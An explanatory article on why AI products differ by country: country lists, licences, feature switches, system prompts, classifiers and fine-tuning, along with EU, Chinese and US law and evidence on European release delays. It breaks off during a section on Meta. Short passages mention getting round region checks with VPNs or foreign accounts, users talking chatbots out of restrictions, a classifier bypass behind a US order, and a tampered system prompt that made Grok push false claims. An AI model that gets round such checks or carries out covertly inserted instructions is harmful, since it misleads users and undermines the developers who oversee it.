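# Why AI developers ship different models, or none, in different countries

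## How an AI product can be made to differ by country

AI developers may release a model months later in one region than in another, leave out a feature, change what the model will talk about, or keep the product off a market altogether. iPhones in the European Union run Apple's current software without Siri AI, the company's rebuilt assistant. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes this to a European competition law. When people around the world began to try the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. On 12 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic switched off its model Claude Fable 5 for all customers worldwide because the US government had barred foreign nationals from using it, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

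A developer can make an AI product differ by country at any of several stages. Most people use AI through a hosted service, where the model runs on the developer's own servers and users reach it through an app or through a programming interface (API) that other software can call. The service checks the user's account and apparent location, and the app offers the functions enabled for that user. The service then adds its own written instructions to the user's question before passing it to the model, whose training shapes the answer. A smaller program may also screen the question and the answer. A change to an early stage, such as the location check, takes minutes to undo and is obvious to anyone, while a change in training takes weeks or longer to undo and outsiders may never be able to identify it.

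### From the country list to the training data

The bluntest method is to limit a product to a list of countries. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists the places where its API works but not the places where it doesn't, so the only sign that a country is excluded is its absence from the list. Under OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*, people who use the services outside the listed places risk losing their accounts. A developer can change such a list almost at once. For example, Anthropic received the government's letter about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and announced the shutdown the same day. Such a change is also easy to detect, since anyone in the country can try to log in.

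The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained parameters for anyone to download and run, so it can restrict use by country only through the licence. The terms of Llama 4, a family of open-weight models from Meta, give no rights in its multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) to individuals domiciled in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. Customers who use products containing these models are exempt from the restriction. Meta tells developers that a company from outside the EU may distribute such products there, so a Boston firm may sell Parisians a product that a Paris firm may not build. The Chinese company Tencent (2025) restricts by territory instead, and its licence for the image generator Hunyuan Image 3.0 does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea. Terms like these change who has permission to use a model without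 changing how it behaves. A developer can drop an exclusion by publishing new terms, but it cannot recall copies that people already have. The terms are public, but compliance with them is much harder to observe.

A feature switch is a setting that turns a function on or off by region within a product that is otherwise on sale. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features for writing, images and notifications, is off in mainland China, but AppleInsider (2026) reported that its menu briefly appeared in users' settings there on 30 March 2026. This suggests that the software was already in place. Some switches differ by device within a region. EU users have Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones, iPads or the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. Availability can also depend on another company, as Apple offers its ChatGPT extension only where OpenAI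 offers ChatGPT.

A developer can also change the system prompt, the text instructions placed ahead of the user's question. A service could add a line for users in one country only, for example to keep the model from commenting on candidates in an election there. The edit takes effect with the next conversation and leaves the trained parameters unchanged. In May 2025, after an unauthorised edit to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok, it began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated things. That edit was not specific to one country, but it showed how a prompt change can alter a model's answers. Users noticed quickly, and xAI reversed the edit and began publishing its prompts.

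A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for a long time, because a model may refuse a question on one try and answer it on the next. Suppose a model refuses a question 10% of the time in one country and 30% of the time in another. A tester who asks once in each country will get the same result about two times in three, and will then probably conclude that the model behaves the same in both. To detect the difference, the tester would have to ask many times in each country.

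A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes one in unusual detail. It watches for cybersecurity requests that could help an attacker, and Anthropic sets it to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a request that narrowly gets past the filter is still safe. According to the same account, Fable 5, which is for the general public, and Mythos 5, which is for a small group of vetted organisations, share one underlying model and differ in the safeguards around it. Anthropic split them by customer, but the same mechanism could split them by country.

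Changing a classifier takes longer than editing a line of text but much less time than building a model. In the eighteen days between the government's order and its repeal, Anthropic trained a new classifier. It blocks the bypass that prompted the order in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model. Without such a notice, users can hardly tell whether a filter blocked an answer or the model itself refused. Sometimes the filtering is visible, as in early 2025, when DeepSeek's app would write part of an answer on the screen and then erase it.

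Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing model behaves by changing its parameters, typically using examples of the answers the developer wants. A developer that has kept the earlier version can return to it quickly, but making a new regional version requires another training run and another round of testing, since training on one subject can shift behaviour on others. A more extensive option is to train a separate model from the start on its own data. No setting can restore what that data left out, so the developer can only undo the difference by replacing the model. An outsider will easily notice that two such models differ, since their knowledge and mistakes differ throughout, but cannot easily tell which differences the developer intended.

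A good way to find the source of an open-weight model's refusal is to put the same question to the developer's app and to a downloaded copy run outside the developer's service. If only the app refuses, the cause is an instruction or a classifier, and if both refuse, the cause is in the training. Nobody outside the company can run this test on a closed model.

### How a service guesses where a user is

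All the regional measures except the licence and the choice of what to sell depend on guessing where the user is, most commonly from their network (IP) address. Internet providers hold blocks of addresses, and the service looks up each visitor's address in a commercial database that matches those blocks to countries. A virtual private network defeats this by routing traffic through a computer in another country, so the service receives that computer's address instead.

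Developers therefore look for clues that are harder to change. A phone number includes a country code, so a company that verifies numbers, as OpenAI does when an account creates its first API key, has that clue whether or not it uses it. A payment card shows where the bank is, and OpenAI blocks customers who pay with cards from countries not on its list. An app-store account has a home country, though this used to be a weak barrier. According to heise online's *Apple devices from China*, while Apple was withholding Apple Intelligence from the EU, people there could get it by signing in with an American account. The place of purchase is the hardest clue for a user to change. Apple Intelligence does not work on any device bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, Apple turns it off only if the owner is in mainland China and also has an account registered there, so a visitor from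 Canada can still use it.

Companies also differ in how they treat travellers. Apple Intelligence keeps working when a user crosses a border, whereas ChatGPT customers may have trouble logging in from an unsupported country. They may also keep seeing the "unsupported country" error after they return, until they clear their browser's stored data.

None of these clues reveals citizenship. A French engineer in San Francisco has an American network address, phone number and bank card, and an American student in Paris may have French ones. This doesn't matter for most laws, which protect or regulate people in a particular place. But the order on Fable 5 covered foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees, and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. Much of the traffic also arrives through the API from other companies' software,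 so the developer may see a corporate customer and know nothing about the person typing, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Identity checks would help only partly, because most American driving licences do not show citizenship. Anthropic had just added a clause to its privacy policy allowing it to ask some users for a government ID, such as a driving licence or passport, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*.

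### The laws that come up most often

Five bodies of law come up repeatedly in arguments over regional releases. The three European ones base their largest fines on a company's worldwide annual sales.

| Law | What brings a company under it | Began to apply | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Handling personal data while established in the EU, or while offering goods or services to people there or monitoring them | 25 May 2018 | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
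| Digital Markets Act (EU) | Designation by the European Commission as a "gatekeeper" | 2 May 2023; first gatekeepers' duties from March 2024 | 10% of worldwide turnover; 20% for repeated infringement |
| AI Act (EU), rules for general-purpose models | Placing such a model on the EU market, wherever the developer is | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
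| Interim Measures for generative AI services (China) | Offering generative AI to the public in mainland China | 15 August 2023 | No fine of their own; suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| Export controls (US) | Sending a controlled item abroad, or releasing controlled technology to a foreign national | Current statute: August 2018 | Civil: $300,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the transaction's value. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison |

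The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires a legal basis for every use of personal data. AI developers must meet this requirement both when they train models on text and pictures about real people and when they collect what users type. The UK kept a nearly identical law after leaving the EU. A data protection authority can fine a company and also order it to stop processing personal data, which for a chatbot amounts to shutting it down.

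The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies only to very large platforms that connect businesses with their customers, such as Apple's iPhone operating system. The companies that run these platforms, called gatekeepers, must, among other things, let competitors' products work with their own systems on comparable terms. A company with worldwide sales of $400 billion, somewhat less than Apple's, could be fined up to $40 billion for one infringement of the DMA, compared with $16 billion under the GDPR and $12 billion under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

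Those rules cover models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other companies build on. Developers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking the rules in their first year, from August 2025 to August 2026, so evidence from that period is of little use for judging how they work when enforced. The Act's higher maximum fine of 7% applies to practices it prohibits, such as social scoring.

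China's Interim Measures make providers responsible for what their services generate and require a security assessment before the launch of any service that can influence public opinion. The measures exempt services that the mainland public cannot use, so a Chinese company has a legal reason to run one version at home and another abroad. Violators face penalties under other laws, the heaviest being fines under the Personal Information Protection Law of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

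The Commerce Department issues American export controls. Under their "deemed export" rule, which is important for AI, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Greenberg Traurig calls the Fable 5 order the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

### Four outcomes that reports run together

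An AI product can launch late in a country, launch with fewer features, launch with altered answers, or not launch at all. Headlines often don't distinguish between these, and even careful counts combine some of them. The main European figure in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report published by the research organisation GovAI, is that 11% of model releases were "delayed or not released".

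The length of a delay is the number of days between a product's release in the United States and its release elsewhere, and nobody knows it until the delay ends. Apple Intelligence reached American iPhones in October 2024 and European ones in April 2025, according to The Next Web's *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (2026). That is a delay of about five months. A product can also arrive on time with fewer features. Europeans received Apple's 2026 iPhone software, including its new photo-editing and browsing tools, without Siri AI. Altered answers don't appear in release dates or feature lists, so a chart of availability can't distinguish a chatbot that avoids political questions from one that answers them.

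Withholding means not offering a product where the developer could technically offer it, and on any given day it looks the same as a long delay. Apple's headline calls Siri AI "delayed" in the EU, but the text below it gives no timeline. The case can be counted as zero, one or two withheld products, depending on what counts as a product. If the product is the iPhone's software, Apple released it in the EU with fewer features. If the product is the assistant, Apple withheld it, and Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026) found it still missing on 5 December 2026. Apple's new smart home display can be counted too, since Charlton (2026) reported in *Apple HomeView Won't Be Available in the European Union* that Apple would keep it out of the EU because Siri AI was unavailable on iPhones there.

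## Four explanations of why products differ by region

People disagree about why Siri AI is missing from European iPhones. Companies usually blame the law, while regulators and campaign groups reply that the companies could launch if they wanted to. Two other explanations concern the product itself. According to a theory from legal scholarship, companies often find it cheapest to sell everyone the version that satisfies the strictest regulator. OpenAI, by contrast, describes a shared model that it adapts for each country. More than one explanation can apply at once, since a company with a real legal problem may also welcome the pressure that its product's absence puts on the regulator.

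### The law makes waiting rational

In July 2024 Meta said it would keep a forthcoming multimodal Llama model out of the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Two months later Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies argued in an open letter that European regulators had been inconsistent about whether companies could train models on Europeans' data. They asked for quick, clear decisions that would hold across the EU. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, made similar complaints about the AI Act and asked the European Commission to pause parts of it for two years.

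A company in this position may risk a large fine by launching and lose only a modest amount by waiting. Suppose a feature would earn $20 million a month in the EU, and the company sees a 5% chance that a regulator later finds it unlawful. Suppose the fine would be $4 billion, a tenth of the DMA's maximum for a company with sales of $400 billion. The expected fine is $200 million, so the company does better to wait if it expects a clear answer within ten months. A real company would also count the customers it might lose to rivals in the meantime. But because the fines depend on worldwide sales and a European launch brings in only European revenue, a company that earns little in Europe has the most reason to hold back.

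A company waiting for a regulator to clarify the law should be able to stop waiting soon after it gets an answer. A company that understands the law but finds compliance unacceptable has no such answer to wait for. Apple's complaint is closer to the second case. When it first withheld Apple Intelligence from the EU, in June 2024, it said that the DMA's requirement to work with competitors' products could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its own. Clearer guidance might narrow that disagreement but would not remove it.

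### The company chooses to stay out

The DMA does not prohibit anyone from launching an assistant, and the Commission says gatekeepers are welcome to offer their services in Europe if they follow the rules. On this view, Apple can give rival assistants comparable access to the iPhone, and choosing to offer no assistant instead is a business decision. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, described Apple's 2024 decision as "another way of disabling competition" where the company already had a stronghold. The European consumer group BEUC backed the DMA because it expected the law to give people more choice of digital services.

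The Austrian privacy group noyb made a similar argument about Meta. In June 2024 it filed complaints in eleven European countries over Meta's plan to train AI on people's Facebook and Instagram posts. After the Irish data protection authority asked Meta to delay the training, Meta said it could not launch its assistant in Europe yet, because the assistant would be second-rate without local data. noyb answered that Meta could have asked users for their consent. Meta launched the assistant in the EU in March 2025 with a model it had not trained on EU users' posts, which shows that it could legally launch without that training. This doesn't prove that Meta was bluffing in 2024, because it may have changed its mind about quality or spent the nine months settling other questions with regulators.

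A company may deliberately give up European sales by withholding a feature, in the hope that customers will blame the EU and politicians will soften the rule. A softer rule could be worth more to the company than its European sales, because other governments copy European laws. When the EU was adopting the Digital Markets Act in 2022, the UK was considering a similar law, and some American legislators were interested in one too. A company that opens its system to competitors in Europe also shows every other government that it can do so.

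This argument is hard to confirm because Apple would act in much the same way whether it wanted leverage or sincerely believed that the DMA endangers its users. In either case, it would leave the feature out, say why in public and ask for the law to change. Its public statements are therefore weak evidence of its motives, and so are its critics' accusations.

### One strict version for everyone

*The Brussels Effect* (2012), by the Columbia law professor Anu Bradford, argues that EU rules spread around the world without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Companies that want to sell in Europe adopt the European standard, and many then apply it everywhere because a single version is cheaper. Bradford calls this the de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect may follow, in which companies that have already paid to comply lobby their own governments to adopt the same rule, so that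 competitors at home have to pay as well.

As Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, set out the theory, it has five conditions:

1. The regulator has a large market that companies cannot easily do without. American carmakers sold almost no cars in Europe, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals had little effect on them. Japanese and Korean manufacturers, which sold many cars there, did adjust.
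2. The regulator has the expertise and the legal powers to enforce its rules, including the power to shut out companies that break them.
3. It prefers stricter rules than other governments do.
4. It regulates something that cannot move away. European consumers stay in Europe, whereas investors can take their money to another country.
5. The company's product or conduct is "non-divisible", meaning that the law, the technology or the cost prevents the company from keeping different standards in different markets.

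The first four conditions explain why foreign companies obey EU rules in Europe, but only the fifth gives them a reason to follow the same rules elsewhere.

A product can be non-divisible because separate versions cost too much. Dow Chemical said it made all its products comply with the EU's chemicals law, wherever it sold them. The reason can also be legal. The EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell after American authorities had approved it, and this ended the deal because two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. The reason can also be technical, as in Bradford's example of Google, which changed its practices worldwide because it found it hard to isolate its data collection in Europe.

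Other products are easy to divide by region. Film distributors put region codes on DVDs to release different versions at different times and prices, and an employer can follow European rules on holidays in Europe without applying them to staff elsewhere. In such cases EU rules affect what companies do only in Europe. Bradford also warned that non-divisibility may not last, because companies that dislike a rule have a reason to develop technology for splitting the product.

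Whether a developer ships different versions of an AI product by region depends partly on what a rule requires it to change. It can turn off a function for European accounts and keep the same model. If it must remove certain data from training, it needs either a second model or one compliant model for everyone. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used the term "early forking" for cases where two versions diverge at an early step in development and the company must then maintain both. They expected early forking to push companies towards a single version.

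Siegmann and Anderljung, writing while the AI Act was still a draft, compare the cost of keeping two versions of a product with the cost of giving everyone the European one. Once a company has paid to design a compliant product for Europe, extending it to other countries adds only the costs that grow with the number of users. These are small if the rule requires better documentation or a more secure design, but they can be large if it requires people to supervise the system. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report they cite. A company with that many moderators has a reason to do only as much moderation in each country as the rules there require.

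From this comparison they made several predictions:

- Parts of the AI Act would probably change products outside Europe, especially those of large American technology companies whose systems the draft classed as "high-risk". The likeliest cases were medical devices, some software for managing workers, certain legal technology and some biometric systems.
- The effect would be weaker in markets that already differ from country to country, such as credit scoring and many government uses.
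- The general-purpose models behind chatbots might also change, although the draft did not class them as high-risk. Their developers could build in some of the European requirements so that other companies' products based on the models would comply by default.
- There was a modest chance that labels on AI-generated content would spread, because removing them outside Europe might look dishonest.
- Much of the DMA would not spread, because separate versions might cost little and the conduct that the law prohibits is profitable.
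- China would be less likely than the EU to shape products abroad, because companies often make separate products for the Chinese market already. Chinese companies' exports were a possible exception.

Siegmann and Anderljung also thought that the DMA and its companion law on online content might affect how large technology companies deploy AI in Europe more than the AI Act would. Apple's decision to leave Siri AI off European iPhones fits their guess about the DMA. They also accepted part of the companies' argument. The Commission estimated that the AI Act would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it commissioned put the figure as high as 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung wrote that costs like these might lead developers to launch in other markets first and reach Europe later, and that small companies would probably hold back more than large ones.

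Bradford's theory explains missing features less well. In *Exporting Standards*, a company must either comply or give up the European market, and companies rarely give it up. But Apple could leave out only the assistant and stay in the market. The EU has less leverage over a company that can give up one feature at a time, even if the European market is just as large.

### One model with local layers

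OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) argues that only a few countries can build the most capable models themselves, so most governments need a way to adapt someone else's. OpenAI would supply the same underlying model everywhere and adjust it for local languages, laws and customs. The paper's first example is a pilot version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which includes the national curriculum and local teaching methods.

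OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, sets limits on these adjustments. Some of the limits apply everywhere, including to local versions made under OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments. OpenAI says it will not let its models help with severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them to manipulate people or erode participation in civic life. It also promises to protect users' privacy.

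OpenAI makes further promises about its direct-to-consumer products, such as ChatGPT. Users should have easy access to reliable safety-critical information. Localization may change the language or tone of an answer but not the substance or balance of the facts. If ChatGPT leaves something out for legal reasons, it will tell the user in that response what kind of information is missing and why. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the following month, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity, and admits that its models do not yet fully behave as the *Model Spec* describes.

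The *Model Spec* rules out local changes that override its binding rules, "except as it relates to legal compliance". So a government that wants ChatGPT to leave out a subject can pass a law against discussing it, and in that case OpenAI promises users a notice. If the law banned some kind of health advice, this exception would conflict with the promise to provide safety-critical information.

Businesses that build their own products on OpenAI's models have more freedom. OpenAI encourages but does not require them to follow the promises it makes about its consumer products. Under the *Model Spec*, a business customer's instructions outrank those of the people using its product. Objectivity is a default that the business can override with an explicit instruction. A company could therefore tell its chatbot to argue for one side of a political question, as long as it stayed within OpenAI's usage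 policies and the ban on manipulation.

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). G42 is an AI group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, and OpenAI officials told Semafor that the country's government would use the chatbot. The plan was to fine-tune ChatGPT to be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic, and it might also have content restrictions. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

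The two companies already had close ties. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, G42 is a partner in a large data centre project in Abu Dhabi, the first deal under OpenAI for Countries. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, also owns shares in OpenAI.

According to Albergotti, OpenAI would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, and where Emirati law prohibits some content, it would adapt the answers and tell the user. The February policy promises this for consumer products, but it is less clear that the promise covers the government's version. If G42 or a ministry runs that version as its own product, OpenAI's published rules would allow a political slant short of manipulation and would not require the product to tell users what it leaves out. If OpenAI offers it directly to the public, the rules on objectivity and notice would apply.

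It would also be harder to tell users when fine-tuning has affected an answer. A separate filter can show a message each time it blocks an answer, but a model that has learned from examples to describe a subject in a certain way may have nothing to trigger such a message.

It is still unknown which subjects the UAE version would avoid, who would write its rules, and whether the political line was something only one side of the talks hoped for. No launch appears to have been reported by early December 2026. The companies have since made other deals. Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI*, which carries the state news agency's account, reports that Abu Dhabi organisations signed four agreements with OpenAI around the start of November 2026. One is a five-year agreement with Inception42, a subsidiary of G42, to bring OpenAI's models into government,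 business and education. Under two of the projects, OpenAI's models run in data centres inside the UAE. The account does not mention a locally tuned chatbot or any content rules. Running a model inside a country changes where the data goes but does not by itself change the model's answers.

Albergotti doubts that governments will control chatbots as well as they have controlled social media. A model's answers are somewhat unpredictable, and users can sometimes talk it out of its restrictions. People who dislike the official version can also switch to an open-weight model.

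### Where the explanations disagree

If laws caused the delays, products should be late where those laws apply. The UK has a data protection law much like the EU's but is not subject to the DMA or the AI Act. A feature that is available in London but not in Paris therefore suggests that the cause is one of those two laws or some other difference between the markets. If a feature is missing from both cities, the cause could be data protection law, translation work or a shortage of computing capacity. The companies' explanation that laws caused the delays would be more plausible if products arrived soon after a regulator clarified a rule, and less plausible if products were just as late in countries without strict laws.

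**Is withholding a bargaining move?** The strongest evidence that it is would be a company launching the same product after a political concession that didn't affect whether the product was lawful. Other evidence would include internal documents that discuss public pressure, or a company making a change for another government that it says is impossible in Europe. A company's case would be stronger if it had offered the regulator a detailed design for complying and the regulator had rejected it. Complaints that coincide with a review of the law prove little, since a company with a sincere objection would also complain then.

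Bradford's theory predicts that companies will sell one compliant version everywhere when a second version is expensive. If regional versions were cheap, the Brussels effect would be more limited, OpenAI's approach would be practical, and companies would have a weaker claim that they stayed out of Europe because of the expense. Apple's objection would remain, because Apple argues that the version the DMA requires would be worse for users however little it cost to build. The most useful evidence would be the staff time, testing and computing that developers have spent on regional versions, and any loss of quality.

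**Do protections against harm differ?** OpenAI's policy implies that its models should refuse in every country to help build a biological weapon, even if other behavior varies locally. Testing this would require sending the same dangerous requests to the same product in several countries and comparing refusal rates. A consistent gap would suggest that the policy isn't being followed, but a gap on questions about a monarchy would not, because a model can be censored on politics and still refuse to help with weapons. Some differences may also come from laws that require extra protection in one place, for instance for children. The Brussels effect would then predict that developers extend that protection to everyone if separate versions are expensive.

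## How often Europe has waited, and whether its laws were the cause

Complaints about late AI products tend to rest on a few famous cases, which cannot show how often models arrive on time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper by researchers at GovAI, covers 375 releases of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. The researchers compared when each model became available in the EU, the UK and the United States. Where a model reached the EU or the UK late or never, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

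About 89% of the models reached the EU without a delay, compared with about 93% for the UK. Europe has usually had new models as soon as America did, and the question is whether its laws caused the delays for the remaining 11% and 7%.

### What the count contains

GovAI's total of 68 delays and non-releases appears to add the EU and UK figures together. Eleven per cent of 375 models is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which makes 67, and rounding easily accounts for the difference. Many of the models that were late in the UK were probably also late in the EU, so the 68 cases involve perhaps 40 to 50 models. A model that one legal problem kept out of both markets counts twice.

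One decision can also produce several cases of delay. Anthropic opened its Claude app to the public in the United States and the UK in July 2023, but not in the EU until May 2024. The study gives a 71-day delay for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in March 2024, when Europeans had already been without the app for nearly eight months. Anthropic released other models during that time, such as Claude 2.1 in November 2023, and each could count as a separate late release even though the obstacle was the same.

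The Opus delay matters more than most because Opus was then the best model in the world by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. It is the only delay of a top-ranked model that the researchers report for the EU, and they found none for the UK. European software companies could still use Opus through the API from the first day, but people who wanted to chat with it on a website had to wait.

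Meta has the worst record of the four companies. About 26% of its releases reached the EU late or not at all, compared with about 15% for the UK. Each rate is more than twice the average for that market.

The researchers also found that delays have generally become rarer. From January to May 2026, no publicly released model was late or missing in either market. The models that were late or missing had been given only to vetted organisations, mostly for security reasons. The researchers suggest that delays have become rarer because companies have built up their legal departments and have more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators have made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models.

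The number of late models may also have fallen because, once a developer has launched its app in Europe, its next model usually arrives there as an update to a product that regulators already know. So new kinds of product could still be running into trouble.

### Six late products

The study counts models, so it records a missing app feature only if a model is missing too. The table below covers six well-known products, with each wait measured from the day the developer opened the product to the American public or to ordinary paying subscribers.

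| Product | United States | First EU countries | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bard, Google's first chatbot | 21 March 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 114 |
| Claude app, from Anthropic | 11 July 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 308 |
| Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's apps | 27 September 2023 | 20 March 2025 | 540 |
| AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries | 14 May 2024 | 26 March 2025 | 316 |
| Advanced Voice Mode, for spoken conversation with ChatGPT | 24 September 2024 | 22 October 2024 | 28 |
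| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 81 |

The Bard dates come from Google's announcements, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) and *Bard's latest update* (Krawczyk and Subramanya, 2023). The American date for the Claude app comes from Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023), and the European date comes from The Irish Times' *Anthropic launches its Claude assistant in Europe* (2024). Markeviciute's *Consumer waiting game* gives the same months for Sora and AI Overviews.

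Some of the figures depend heavily on the choice of dates. Meta AI began as an American trial in September 2023 and expanded to more than a dozen other countries in April 2024. Counting from April, Europeans waited 336 days. Some products also have no single European date. AI Overviews, for example, started in some EU countries, including Germany, Ireland and Spain, but not in France.

These products are also famous partly because they were late, so they are a poor guide to the typical wait. Markeviciute puts that wait at three to five months for major technology products, including some without AI.

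The UK usually waited less than the EU. It got Bard and the Claude app on the same day as the United States, and it waited 93 days for AI Overviews and 378 for Meta AI, in both cases several months less than the EU. Sora, however, reached the UK and France on the same day.

### What held them up

The GovAI researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. They think nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three cases belong to neither group.

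Most of the regulatory cases concern data protection law, especially training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video had more trouble than text-only models. A likely reason is that a face or a voice can identify a person by itself. A developer can remove names and addresses from text fairly easily, but can't remove the person from a portrait without destroying the portrait.

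Public sources can be misleading about causes. A company that is short of computing capacity, or whose product is not good enough yet, may prefer to cite the law. Sometimes a company gives no reason, and the researcher has to rely on what journalists believed at the time. The study has also not been through formal peer review, though GovAI's reports receive extensive comments before publication. The reliability of the figure of 56 depends on the evidence in individual cases, which varies a lot in quality.

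Bard is one of the better-documented cases. Business Insider reported that Google had to postpone the chatbot's European launch after a data protection authority raised concerns. The authority was Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which takes the lead on Google because its European headquarters are in Dublin. In June 2023 the commission said that Google planned to launch within days but had not yet shown it an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched a month later, after adding more information and controls for users, and agreed to report back to the commission after three months.

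A regulator clearly delayed Bard, but for about 30 of the 114 days. The other 84 came before the objection became public. Google may have spent them preparing for European law or working on translation, since the July launch also brought Bard to Brazil and added most of its more than 40 languages. Translation cannot be the whole explanation, because in May Google opened Bard in English in about 180 countries and left out Ireland.

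For Claude the evidence is more circumstantial. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* attributes the wait to stricter data protection rules, but it cites other media reports for this. The changes Anthropic made at launch fit that account. According to The Decoder, Anthropic made its Irish subsidiary the "data controller", the company legally responsible for users' personal data, and set a 30-day limit for keeping data.

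The early opening of the API also fits the legal explanation. A business that builds on the API is normally the controller for its own customers' data, and Anthropic mostly processes that data on the business's behalf. When Anthropic runs the app itself, it has the main legal responsibility. But Anthropic was then quite small, and may simply have given Europe a lower priority.

OpenAI's two delays are harder to attribute to the law. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, summarised the explanations circulating that November: the DMA for Apple, the AI Act for OpenAI and the GDPR for Meta. The AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, and commentators connected this ban with Advanced Voice Mode, which can respond to a speaker's tone. But OpenAI launched the feature in the EU in October 2024, and the ban did not apply until February 2025. The Act could have prompted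 a four-week legal review, but its ban could not have made the feature unlawful during the delay.

On 20 January 2025, six weeks after the American launch of Sora, Fortune (2025) blamed Europe's laws for Sora's absence from Europe. Sora arrived 39 days later, although EU law had not loosened in the meantime. OpenAI had been so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new Sora accounts on the day of the American launch.

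Comparing the EU with the UK is more informative than any company's statement. Their data protection laws are nearly identical, so if the text of those laws were the whole cause, the two rates should be about equal. The GovAI researchers attribute the gap to EU authorities enforcing the law more aggressively and taking longer to clarify how it applies to training and running language models.

The Irish waited 223 days longer than the British for AI Overviews, though both speak English. This is evidence against the idea that Europe waits because American products need translating rather than because of its laws.

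The wait for AI Overviews also shows a gap in the study, which tracks model releases and mostly leaves out search features and phone assistants. The researchers found no strong evidence that any law other than data protection law had delayed a model. But the DMA covers Google's search engine, so if it makes Google cautious, the effect should appear in those omitted products. The finding that data protection matters most therefore applies to models. Apple's 2024 and 2026 delays, which Apple blames on the DMA, are not in the dataset because Apple is not one of the four companies studied.

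The conclusion that the AI Act did not cause the delays is also provisional, because the study period ended before fines under the Act's rules for general-purpose models began. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could create obstacles later.

People who agree on the cause still disagree about how to respond. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, told Markeviciute in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* that policymakers should take delayed access into account when they write and apply AI rules. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer who works with noyb, the privacy group that filed complaints against Meta, considers data protection a fundamental right that developers should design for. She also says that people who post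 in public generally do not expect companies to train AI on their posts.

The month that Google lost over Bard gives each side something. Europeans got the chatbot later, and they got it with better privacy controls.

Data protection law can greatly restrict what a company does without delaying a release. The social network X trained its chatbot Grok on Europeans' public posts without waiting for the regulator's agreement. The Irish authority took it to court, and X agreed to stop permanently. Grok stayed available, so a list of late releases would not include this case.

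### Meta's long wait

Meta had the longest delay in the table and the highest rate in the study, and its dealings with regulators are unusually well documented. In spring 2024 it told European users that from 26 June it would train its models on adults' public posts and pictures on Facebook and Instagram. It relied on "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful purpose and people's rights do not outweigh that purpose. Users could object by filling in a form.

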